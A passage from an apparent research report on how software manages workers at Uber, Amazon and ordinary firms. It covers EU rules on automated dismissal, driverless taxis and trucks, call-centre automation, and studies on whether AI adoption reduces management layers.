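Software much simpler than Andon Labs' agent has managed people on a far larger scale for more than a decade. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use software to hire workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them, while people still do nearly all the driving and delivering, apart from a growing number of driverless taxis. Ride-hailing and delivery are therefore the industries where firms are most likely to have automated managerial tasks before manual work.

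### One ride-hailing trip

At a firm with shifts, a manager draws up a rota. A ride-hailing app instead raises its prices when demand is high to encourage drivers to log on, and each driver decides whether working is worth the petrol. Drivers put a lot of work into that decision. *The Ghost of Middle Management* (Vertesi and Enriquez, 2025) draws on 2019 interviews with 40 people who drove for Uber, Lyft or Amazon Flex, a scheme in which people deliver Amazon parcels in their own cars. One driver used spreadsheet skills from graduate school to work out when to drive.

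When a passenger requests a ride, the software chooses a driver and offers them the trip, a job once done by a dispatcher with a radio. A taxi driver who found the road flooded could call the dispatcher back, while an app driver finds a way round alone or asks other drivers in an online group. App drivers can refuse a trip, but drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted rides they thought unsafe, because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

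The software also sets the price. In many cities, local officials used to set taxi fares, so the software took over work that managers had often never done.

The driver's phone reports the car's position during the trip, and the passenger rates the driver afterwards. A taxi company used to learn about bad driving from complaints, or from a supervisor who checked on the drivers. Now passengers do the supervisor's job of evaluating drivers, without pay. Vertesi and Enriquez borrow the term "laundered control" for this, because the company still controls the driver but the judgement seems to come from the customer.

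The last step is the sanction, which the owner or a personnel officer once decided. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated accounts whose reviews stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Deactivated drivers lost their income from Uber. Uber now says it uses human reviews and lets drivers appeal, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

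Jarrahi, Möhlmann and Lee (2023) conclude in *Algorithmic Management* that Uber and Lyft have automated nearly every function of a traditional manager, though people still handle some tasks, such as complaints and conflicts. This strongly supports the task version of the sequencing claim, but few of these functions belonged to middle managers, as in Reinhardt's account of Uber.

### One warehouse shift

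Warehouse software manages employees in a single building in many of the same ways. The table follows a shift at the example warehouse, which has 200 pickers, ten shift leads and two operations managers. The steps are a composite, since few sites would automate all of them to the same degree.

| Step | What the software does | Who used to do it | Who handles exceptions now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
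| The week before | Forecasts orders and drafts the rota | Operations manager | Shift lead, who finds cover when someone is ill |
| Start of the shift | Sends each picker to a first shelf | Shift lead | Shift lead, when the item is missing or the scanner fails |
| During the shift | Times each pick and enforces a pace | Shift lead, using a standard set by a time-study engineer | Shift lead, when a picker is hurt or an aisle is blocked |
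| End of the shift | Compares each picker's rate with a target | Shift lead | Operations manager, when a picker disputes the figure |
| After several slow weeks | Drafts a warning or dismissal papers | Personnel officer | Personnel officer, who can refuse to send them |

Drafting rotas is the most ordinary of these. *Algorithmic management in a work context* (Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, 2021) reports that shops and service firms widely use software that predicts demand from past sales and seasonal patterns and schedules staff to match, often at short notice. Some firms also monitor workers through wristbands or harnesses that vibrate to steer them towards the behaviour the firm wants. In some warehouses, the pace that software enforces has demoralised workers or led to injuries.

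How far algorithms have taken over dismissal is less clear, even at Amazon, the most-studied case. In the 2021 article, Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues write that algorithms in Amazon's warehouses rate workers' speed and terminate those who fall behind. In the 2023 article, Jarrahi, Möhlmann and Lee write that the algorithms generate the paperwork for termination. Software that dismisses workers has taken over the personnel officer's decision, but if it only prepares the paperwork, how much the officer still decides depends on how often he or she refuses to sign.

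The right-hand column of the table shows the main difference from the ride-hailing trip. Almost every warehouse exception goes to someone the firm pays to deal with it, usually the shift lead, while most exceptions on the app go to the driver.

### Managers whom platforms never hired

Vertesi and Enriquez build their argument on those unassigned exceptions. They say American firms added managers for much of the twentieth century, going from 18 administrators per 100 workers in 1929 to 30 in 1970. In the 1990s investors pressed firms to cut costs by removing layers of management, and firms expected the remaining staff, even at the lowest ranks, to notice and solve problems without waiting for instructions. The companies behind the driving apps developed after this change and took a flat structure for granted, so in Vertesi and Enriquez's account they had no middle managers to dismiss.

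The software replaced only part of what such managers do, which Vertesi and Enriquez call partial replacement. Programs can assign, track and time work because these are well-defined problems. The apps mostly leave out training people, keeping equipment running and responding to the unexpected, which are not well defined. A driver said of the app's training videos that "a kindergartner could do this job", so drivers teach one another in online groups. Some take screenshots to prove that they delivered a parcel where there was no phone signal. Others weigh the cost of renting a car against a week of uncertain income.

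Scheduling is the clearest example of the problem because the software is supposed to handle it. Amazon Flex releases blocks of delivery work through its app, and one driver spent four or five hours every morning trying to book one because they appeared at random times. Some drivers paid outside services, such as "Block Extractor", to book work for them. Vertesi and Enriquez observe that these drivers were in effect employing their own layer of middle management.

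Even much smaller amounts of unpaid work add up. If each of 1,000 drivers spends half an hour a day on planning that a manager would otherwise do, they spend 500 hours a day in total, the equivalent of more than 60 full-time jobs. In the economic models, each driver is spending one-sixteenth of an eight-hour day on coordination, the same share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes up when the manager has a span of 16. The company no longer pays a manager's salary, but drivers still do the managerial work, and it doesn't appear on the payroll because they aren't paid for it.

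How convincing it is to say that drivers have taken on a missing manager's work depends on whether they are really self-employed. Self-employed plumbers also plan their own hours and look after their own tools, and nobody says they have taken on a manager's work. But plumbers set their own prices and can keep their customers, whereas the app sets a driver's price and can cut the driver off. Vertesi and Enriquez also point to a problem that plumbers don't face. Drivers have to depart from the app's instructions to get the job done, for example by driving round a washed-out bridge, and the app may then penalise them for arriving late.

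A more serious limit is that the evidence comes from interviews with 40 drivers, which can show what the app leaves to drivers but not how many managers work in the companies' offices. Vertesi and Enriquez also use "middle management" broadly, to include drawing up schedules and giving workers feedback, which are mostly a first-line supervisor's tasks. Their account best fits the economy version of the sequencing claim, because the platforms took customers from taxi firms that had dispatchers and supervisors. Testing this would mean counting the dispatcher and supervisor jobs lost at those firms, which the interviews didn't cover.

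### Why ordinary firms hand over less

Jarrahi, Möhlmann and Lee doubt that ordinary firms will follow Uber, because work in those firms is more varied and complex. They expect software to do high-volume, repetitive coordination and managers to keep decisions whose scope is hard to define. Near the bottom of the hierarchy, software would divide and assign tasks and evaluate the results while managers supervised and talked to people. Near the top, it would collect information about customers and competitors while managers decided what the information meant for the firm.

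The 2021 article gives more mundane reasons why ordinary firms automate only a few managerial functions. They usually have to buy the software from an outside supplier, at a high price and with uncertain returns, and their managers have to spend time fitting its recommendations into existing work. These firms also already have managers, who stand to gain or lose power from the software. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues find that firms introduce such systems fastest where the systems increase managers' power over workers, as with shift-scheduling software in shops.

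Managers as a group gain control, but individual managers may lose it. When a firm fully delegates a decision to a system, the people who design the system make the important choices, and they are seldom shift leads or operations managers. Managers who stop making a decision also lose the practice that made them good at it. Recruiters who used AI to find candidates, for instance, sometimes accepted its good suggestions without developing their own strategies. Research that Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues cite found that top managers relished bringing AI into their firms, while mid-level and front-line managers were less optimistic.

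The prediction of shared management is partly advice, since Jarrahi, Möhlmann and Lee write for a management magazine and urge firms to create such a partnership. It also doesn't settle what happens to jobs. If software takes over half of what ten shift leads do, the firm could keep all ten or only five, and either way the remaining leads would be in a partnership with software.

### What managers told the OECD

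The widest evidence on ordinary firms comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) draws on a 2024 telephone survey of 6,047 mid-level managers, each at a different firm, in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan. The survey asked about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The table gives the main results from the OECD's summary of the survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

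| | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms with at least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools that instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools that monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools that evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Most common number of tools, out of 15 | ten or more | three to five | one |

These shares are high partly because the OECD defines algorithmic management broadly. Its definition includes software that only collects data about workers, so a firm that records working time electronically could count. A firm with 200 staff also counts in full if it uses a tool for just ten of them. Surveys of workers give much lower figures. *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that a digital system allocates tasks or shifts for 10%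 of workers in Germany and 20% in Spain. In the OECD survey, 78% of firms in each of these countries had at least one tool. The worker surveys are a better guide to how much managing software does, because they count the people it manages.

Outside the United States, firms use software for some management duties much more than for others. In Europe, about twice as many firms use it to instruct workers as to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% of firms use software to reward good performance and 14% to penalise poor performance. The OECD suggests that regulation, attitudes and negotiation with staff may all play a part. The pattern also fits the fact that a mistaken dismissal does much more harm than a mistake in a rota.

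Sixty per cent of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. They also reported higher job satisfaction. Leavitt and Whisler had expected computers to make most middle managers' work more routine, but these answers suggest the opposite. Sixty per cent of managers said they needed analytical skills more than before, against 3% who needed them less, and 32% said the same of social skills such as resolving conflicts.

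Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used algorithmic management tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions. American managers tended to think that the software reduced bias in decisions, while those in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase.

The survey is poorly suited to measuring displacement, whatever its sample size, because everyone who answered was still a manager in 2024. If the tools had eliminated half of a firm's management jobs, the survey would have reached only the managers who stayed, and they might well have reported more autonomy and better decisions.

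The most useful figure would be the number of supervisors per worker before and after a firm adopts these tools. The OECD's summary doesn't give one, and neither do Vertesi and Enriquez or either of the articles by Jarrahi and co-authors. Uber has no earlier figure to compare because it has used such tools from the start. Researchers would need to compare ordinary firms with similar firms that don't use the tools, which are nearly impossible to find in the United States if 90% of firms already use at least one. They could look in Japan, where 60% of firms use none, or compare firms that use two tools with firms that use twelve.

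### Laws that keep a person in the decision

Some firms keep people in these decisions because the law requires it. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own side and contest the result. Article 22 would normally cover a dismissal but not a scanner's choice of the next shelf, so most of what the warehouse software does falls outside it.

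The largest case so far concerns Uber's deactivation of drivers. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers by fully automated decisions and for telling them too little about how the system worked. Uber had already ended the practice. It has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

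Human decisions matter more to drivers when the software is wrong more often. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or about one in seven respondents, were later cleared. The answers are self-reported, and a survey about mistreatment may attract people who have had trouble, but even half that rate would mean a lot of lost income.

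A newer law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, goes further for people who work through apps. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance and consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Workers can contest other significant decisions and ask for a human to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

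EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to an EUobserver count reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had carried out parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

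The directive doesn't cover ordinary employers, so a picker employed by a warehouse is protected by Article 22 but not by the stricter ban on automated dismissal. The OECD notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for an initiative on algorithmic management, which could extend similar rules to other workplaces.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, only what the OECD calls a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules. New York City requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited for bias, but this rule doesn't require a person to make decisions about dismissals. California came closer when its legislature passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it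 would burden businesses that used even harmless tools.

### A manager's job or a review step

A platform can meet a legal requirement for human decisions by using reviewers instead of managers. Suppose it has 10,000 drivers and its software flags 1% of them for suspension each month. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each of the 100 cases needs 25 hours a month, about a sixth of a full-time job. If each case takes three hours because the reviewer has to telephone the driver and go through the trip records, the platform needs about two full-time reviewers. With one supervisor for every 20 drivers, it would need 500 supervisors. Even if the software flagged ten times as many drivers, at three hours a case the platform would need only 19 reviewers.

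The law therefore preserves a human decision and a small number of jobs, which resemble the personnel officer's more than the supervisor's. Their number depends on what regulators accept as a human decision. The Dutch authority's draft guidance, as Rijo (2026) describes it in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, requires a reviewer to have real authority to overrule the software, which rules out a clerk who can only click "confirm". A reviewer with full authority could still agree with the software every time. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues cite research suggesting that people under a heavy workload check automated systems less and accept their output more readily, so a platform that gave each reviewer hundreds of cases a week could meet the requirement on paper without changing many outcomes.

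In warehouses the effect could be larger, because shift leads are already in place and someone with authority has to be available when software proposes a dismissal. But one personnel officer could review dismissals at several sites, so this requirement gives the firm no reason to keep a shift lead for every 20 pickers.

The presumption of employment could create more managerial work than the duty to review would. Employers have to organise sick leave, holidays and working hours, and software can do only some of that. Platforms may still avoid hiring people to do the rest. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) explains that in German food delivery, subcontractors stand between the platform and the rider, and that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly. As long as subcontractors are the employers,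 they will also employ any supervisors the law makes necessary, and the platform will still appear to run without managers.

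## Automation of manual and service work

Uber's app, which took over the dispatcher's job, now sends some passengers in Austin and Atlanta a driverless car from Waymo, which Alphabet owns. In *Manna*, too, the program that directed teenagers later directs robots. Taxis are the example with the clearest dates of software taking over management before machines start to replace workers, but factories and call centres show a different order.

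### Driverless taxis

By 4 November 2026 Waymo's commercial service had about 4,000 vehicles and was giving more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company operates in 15 American cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before.

Most of Waymo's driverless rides take place in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state regulator figures showing that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. The number of cities served is a poor guide to scale because fleet sizes vary widely. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and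 more than 900 in Los Angeles, but just over 50 in Houston and a few dozen in Denver.

If a human driver gives two rides an hour and works 40 hours a week, 500,000 rides a week would take about 6,250 full-time drivers. That is a real loss of work for drivers in San Francisco, but it is small for the industry as a whole. Uber alone arranged about 38 million trips and deliveries a day worldwide in late 2025.

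People still help the cars from a distance. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company put the number of remote agents on duty at any moment at about 70, for 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week. An agent answers when a car asks for information, and the car can reject the advice. Staffing one post around the clock takes just over four full-time people, so 70 posts need roughly 300. The rides they supported would have needed about 5,000 full-time drivers. Half of the agents work abroad, some of them in the Philippines, so part of the remaining work has left the country. (The 300 don't include the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.)

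The economic models treated robots as needing no supervision, but here there is one agent for about every 43 cars, compared with one shift lead for 20 pickers. The comparison is loose, since agents answer questions about the road and don't manage anyone.

It is harder to establish how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes letters to seven American companies that run driverless vehicles. All seven use remote staff but refused to say how often those staff step in. Tesla's remote staff can take over and drive the car at up to 10 miles an hour. According to the Californian figures, Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops for remote help between July and September, about four for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so there is no sign that the cars came to need less help over those six months.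 The help can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

It is also unclear whether a driverless ride costs less than one with a driver. Waymo's cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California last quarter, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas. Uber drivers also travel between fares, but they pay for their own petrol, whereas Waymo bears the whole cost of an empty car. Alphabet's division for smaller businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, but Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's share of the loss. Investors put $16 billion into Waymo in February and lenders added $5 billion in October,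 and this money is paying for much of the expansion for now.

The first signs of an effect on drivers come from Los Angeles. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers there had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing doesn't prove that Waymo was the cause, but shorter hours are what one would expect to see first, because these drivers are contractors who would get fewer trips rather than be laid off.

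Waymo's largest Chinese counterpart is Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of Baidu's third-quarter results, reports that Apollo Go was present in 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the quarter. That is about 21 million miles, compared with Waymo's 33 million in California alone. The 30 cities include London and Hong Kong, where Apollo Go is only testing. In Dubai it runs a commercial service with no one at the wheel, and it doubled its fleet there during the quarter.

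### Why dispatch came before driving

Google began the self-driving project that became Waymo in 2009, and Uber's app took its first passengers in San Francisco in 2010. Uber had automated the dispatcher's job almost from the start. Waymo began charging passengers in Phoenix in December 2018, with safety staff in the cars, and opened rides without them to the general public in October 2020. Automating driving took about ten years longer than automating dispatch, although work on both began at nearly the same time and Google had ample money.

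That is decent evidence that the order reflects how hard the tasks are. A dispatching program needs two locations and a list of free cars, all of which arrive as data. If it picks a car four minutes further away than necessary, a passenger waits four minutes longer. A driving program has to work out from cameras and other sensors whether the shape beside a parked van is a child, and an error can kill.

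The difficulty of driving explains why dispatch was automated first, but it explains only part of the ten-year gap. Uber could grow quickly because millions of people already owned a smartphone and a car, while Waymo has to pay for every vehicle. Uber also opened in many cities first and argued with officials afterwards, which a company putting driverless cars on public roads could not do. Even if Waymo's cars had worked perfectly in 2012, the company would still have needed years to buy enough of them and get permission to run them.

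Dispatching was never a middle manager's job, and taxis are only one industry. Other industries may not automate work in the same order.

### Driverless trucks

Driverless trucks are several years behind driverless taxis. Aurora, the American company that has gone furthest on long-distance routes, had ten driverless trucks in December 2025 and then cut the number to prepare for a new model, according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). That count is doubtful, because a truck with an observer on board saves no wages, and in February TTNews' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) still described operations without an observer as about to start.

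In July 2026 Aurora (2026) announced a second fleet with no one behind the wheel and repeated its target of 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, puts Aurora's total by June at 440,000 miles on ten routes in the southern United States. A long-haul driver covers about 100,000 miles a year, so that total is about a year's work for four or five drivers.

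Aurora reports no collisions caused by its system in 440,000 miles. But large trucks in the United States are involved in fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would almost certainly have had no fatal crashes over that distance either.

The economics look better in trucking than in taxis, at least in theory. From 2027, Aurora aims to charge haulage companies that own their trucks upwards of $0.85 a mile for the automated driver alone, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report from the Chinese finance portal 中财网. The American Transportation Research Institute, the industry's research body, put a human driver's wages and benefits at about $1 a mile in 2024.

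| | Human driver | Aurora's target price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per mile | about $1.00 | $0.85 or more |
| Cost per hour at 50 miles an hour | about $50 | $42.50 or more |
| Driving allowed before a long rest | 11 hours | no limit |
| Driving time for 1,000 miles at 55 miles an hour | 18 hours, plus a 10-hour rest | 18 hours |

The saving per mile is modest, and the last two rows matter more. Aurora's route between Fort Worth and Phoenix is over 1,000 miles, so a lone driver has to stop and sleep. A truck that doesn't have to can carry about twice as much freight in a year, which spreads the price of the vehicle over more loads.

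Aurora hopes to charge these prices, but its costs are far higher. It lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million. Its new hardware should cost half as much as the old. The haulage firm Hirschbach plans to add 500 of the trucks in 2027 and 2028, though the agreement so far is a memorandum of understanding.

Motorways have been harder to automate than city streets, although most people find them easier to drive on. Paxton explains that a loaded truck at full speed needs a very long distance to stop, so software has less time to recover from a mistake, and the rare mistake is catastrophic. The software therefore has to be judged by its worst failure rather than its average performance. Waymo's cars had the same trouble on a smaller scale and stayed off freeways for more than two months in 2026. Several trucking start-ups closed before they solved the problem, and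 both Waymo and Uber gave up on trucks.

Truckers also do work other than driving. When a truck breaks down, the law requires warning devices such as flares on the road behind it, and someone has to get out and place them. Aurora has spent years developing truck-mounted warning lights as a replacement. In Garicano and colleagues' model, those few minutes of roadside work made driving part of a strong bundle.

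Kodiak, a rival, found its first steady business off the highway. About 35 of its trucks haul sand for oil and gas drilling in places with little other traffic, where the surroundings are predictable in the way Simon described. Its highway service had not begun by September. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), the company had completed 93% of its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to run, and planned to launch the service by the end of the year.

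If Aurora's subscription works, trucking could reverse the order seen in taxis. Haulage companies would still buy and manage their own fleets, and the subscription would replace only the driver. The people who plan loads and deal with customers would stay, at least at first.

### Factories and warehouses

Factories are the strongest case against the claim that managers will be displaced first, because robots displaced manual workers there long before AI could write a manager's report. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compares American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007 by how exposed their industries were to industrial robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, which implies a loss of about 400,000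 jobs. The most exposed areas had followed similar trends to other areas before 1990, so an older decline is unlikely to explain the losses.

The claim that middle managers will be displaced first holds only because it is limited to the work people still do, and that limit skews the comparison. Robots took over repetitive jobs in fixed places first, so the remaining manual work is what was too difficult for them. The easy management tasks have not yet been automated in the same way. A comparison today is between the hardest physical tasks and nearly all managerial ones, so it isn't surprising that the managerial ones look easier to automate.

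Warehouse work is being automated unevenly. Amazon announced its millionth robot in July 2025, when it had about 1.5 million employees. Many of these robots carry shelves across a fenced floor to a person who picks out the item. They descend from a system that Amazon bought in 2012, so the picker's walking was automated early, but people still pick items by hand. Walking was easier to automate because the floor is flat and closed to the public.

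The effect of automation on jobs depends on how fast the firm grows. In October 2025 *The New York Times* reported on internal Amazon documents in which the robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and about 600,000 by 2033. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans. Even if the team was right, jobs never created don't count as displacement, so Amazon could automate most of its picking without displacing any pickers as long as sales kept rising.

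Humanoid robots are supposed to remove the need for fenced floors. The best-documented factory trial up to the end of 2025 was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the start-up Figure used its humanoids for 11 months. Figure reported that they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of running time, which is less than a full-time employee would have worked over the same months. Putting the same parts into the same fixture is close to what ordinary robot arms already do, so the trial tested endurance more than versatility.

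### Shops, cleaning and care

Self-checkout tills and ordering kiosks cut cashiers' hours by having unpaid customers scan the goods or enter the orders, much as ride-hailing apps have passengers rate drivers. This avoids the hard problem of building a machine that can handle a bag of loose onions.

Checking the work is another problem with automating services. Dollar General, an American discount chain, removed self-checkout from about 12,000 stores in 2024 because it was losing too much to theft and mistakes. The same year, McDonald's ended a trial of software that took spoken orders at more than 100 drive-throughs. These reversals show that a chain can go back to paying people even after putting machines in thousands of shops. They don't show that the technology can't work, and the speech software of 2024 was far worse than today's.

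Cleaning follows the division Simon described. Autonomous floor scrubbers already work in supermarkets and airports, where the floor is flat and open. A hotel room is harder because a machine would have to deal with things like a duvet on the floor with a guest's passport under it. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid called Neo at $20,000, or $499 a month, and said its staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. At $17 an hour, $499 buys about 29 hours of a cleaner's time, so a robot that reliably did one good hour of housework a day would cost about the same as the cleaner. The monthly fee matters much less than whether the robot can do that work and how much of a remote operator's time it needs.

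*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) measured how robots affect staffing in Japanese nursing homes, using differences in regional subsidies to separate the robots' effect from the kind of home that buys them. Homes that adopted robots, such as lifting aids and monitoring systems, employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. Japan is short of carers, and these robots helped staff rather than replacing them. A cheaper robot that could wash and dress residents might reduce staffing instead.

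### Call centres

Call-centre work is the clearest current example of AI automating hourly service work. It involves no physical labour, and the conversations are already recorded, so a firm has thousands of examples of the job done well.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, the work of 700 full-time agents. In September 2025, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of AI agents. If one supervisor looks after ten support workers, a cut of 4,000 would also remove about 400 supervisors.

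Some firms then changed course. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in May 2025 that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, to work from home. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 redundancies it had attributed to a voice bot, after the finance workers' union challenged them and calls turned out not to be falling as the bank had assumed.

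The rehiring is weaker evidence against automation than it appears. Klarna kept the assistant and hired people for customers who want a person. The new jobs also resemble the app work described earlier more than the jobs they replaced. Both reversals date from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

Call centres offer mixed evidence on whether middle managers will be displaced before manual and service workers. Firms are replacing hourly call-centre workers with software at least as readily as they are replacing managers, which undermines the assumption that low rank protects a job. But call-centre work is cognitive, so the case fits the older distinction between cognitive and physical work.

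### Permits and union contracts

A company has to persuade officials before it can operate driverless vehicles, whereas a firm can schedule its staff by software without prior permission, and any penalty may come years later, as Uber's did.

California shows how much regulation can delay driverless vehicles. Its regulator approved Waymo's expansion from five counties to 18 in August 2026, and the company still expects to enter them gradually. Until 2026, the state had no way to permit heavy driverless trucks. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Aurora's covers testing with a driver on board, the first step the rules require. Days earlier, the Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, had sued the state's motor vehicle department to have the rules repealed (Lockridge, 2026,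 *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Most other states already allow driverless trucks, which helps explain why Aurora's ten routes run across the South.

Dockworkers have gone further than the Teamsters by writing limits on automation into their contract. The International Longshoremen's Association's agreement with employers at Atlantic and Gulf coast ports bars equipment that works with no human involvement. Members ratified it in February 2025, after a three-day strike the previous autumn, and it runs until September 2030. Port cranes are among the easiest heavy machines to automate, because containers come in standard sizes and the public is kept out of terminals. Terminals in Rotterdam and Los Angeles have automated theirs, but on the American east coast the contract keeps crane operators in work.

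American labour law protects workers who form a union but excludes supervisors and managers, so middle managers can't bargain over software the way dockworkers bargain over cranes. This advantage for hourly workers is limited, since only about 6% of employees in the American private sector belong to a union, and most warehouse pickers, cleaners and ride-hailing drivers do not.

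## Whether firms that adopt AI employ fewer managers

The OECD's survey couldn't show whether software displaces managers, because it reached only managers who still had jobs. Several teams of researchers have followed firms over time, using online CVs, job advertisements, surveys and payment records. Some found that managers became a smaller share of the staff, mainly because firms hired other people faster. Only a Canadian study found that the number of managers fell, and it examined robots.

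### Counting layers from CVs

American companies rarely publish their full organisation charts, so Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, inferred the layers of 3,128 listed firms from the online CVs of about seven million employees between 2016 and 2023. For example, they ranked shift leads above warehouse associates if associates at a firm often became shift leads and shift leads rarely moved back. If people moved in both directions between two jobs, they put the jobs in the same layer. The average firm had about ten layers.

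For 1,491 of these firms, Ewens and Giroud also had data on the share of job advertisements that were for AI work. A firm tended to have fewer layers in years when that share was higher, after allowing for its size and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. This held for all four versions of their AI measure.

The effect is small, however. On the broadest measure, a rise of ten percentage points in AI's share of a firm's advertisements goes with about 6% fewer layers, or a little over half a layer in a firm with 11. Such a rise would be very large for an ordinary company. Each estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, so if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten. The four versions of the measure all come from the same kind of data, so their agreement adds little evidence.

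During the period, 18% of the firms in the full sample changed their number of layers, which makes any effect of AI hard to detect. Three-quarters of the changes were additions, so the firms that adopted AI may have added fewer layers than other firms without removing many. The number of layers counted also depends heavily on the method. Another version of the paper, covering 3,454 firms, gives an average of six layers rather than ten, but it also reports flatter hierarchies after AI adoption.

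Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, who built the AI measure that Ewens and Giroud used, studied employees' seniority rather than layers of management. According to Farach's summary, they found that firms investing in AI shifted towards proportionally fewer mid-level and senior employees. This is closer to a count of middle managers, but it is still a share, which can fall without any manager being displaced. In related work they found that firms investing in AI also grew faster, and a growing firm that hires 300 juniors and keeps all its managers will have a lower share of managers. Because both teams used the same AI measure, a flaw in it would affect both results.

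### Software that helps workers coordinate

In *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, Gulati, Puranam and colleagues followed 3,017 listed firms from 2010 to 2019. They used online profiles to sort employees into four levels of seniority and counted the top two as managers, a group that includes middle managers and executives but not first-line supervisors.

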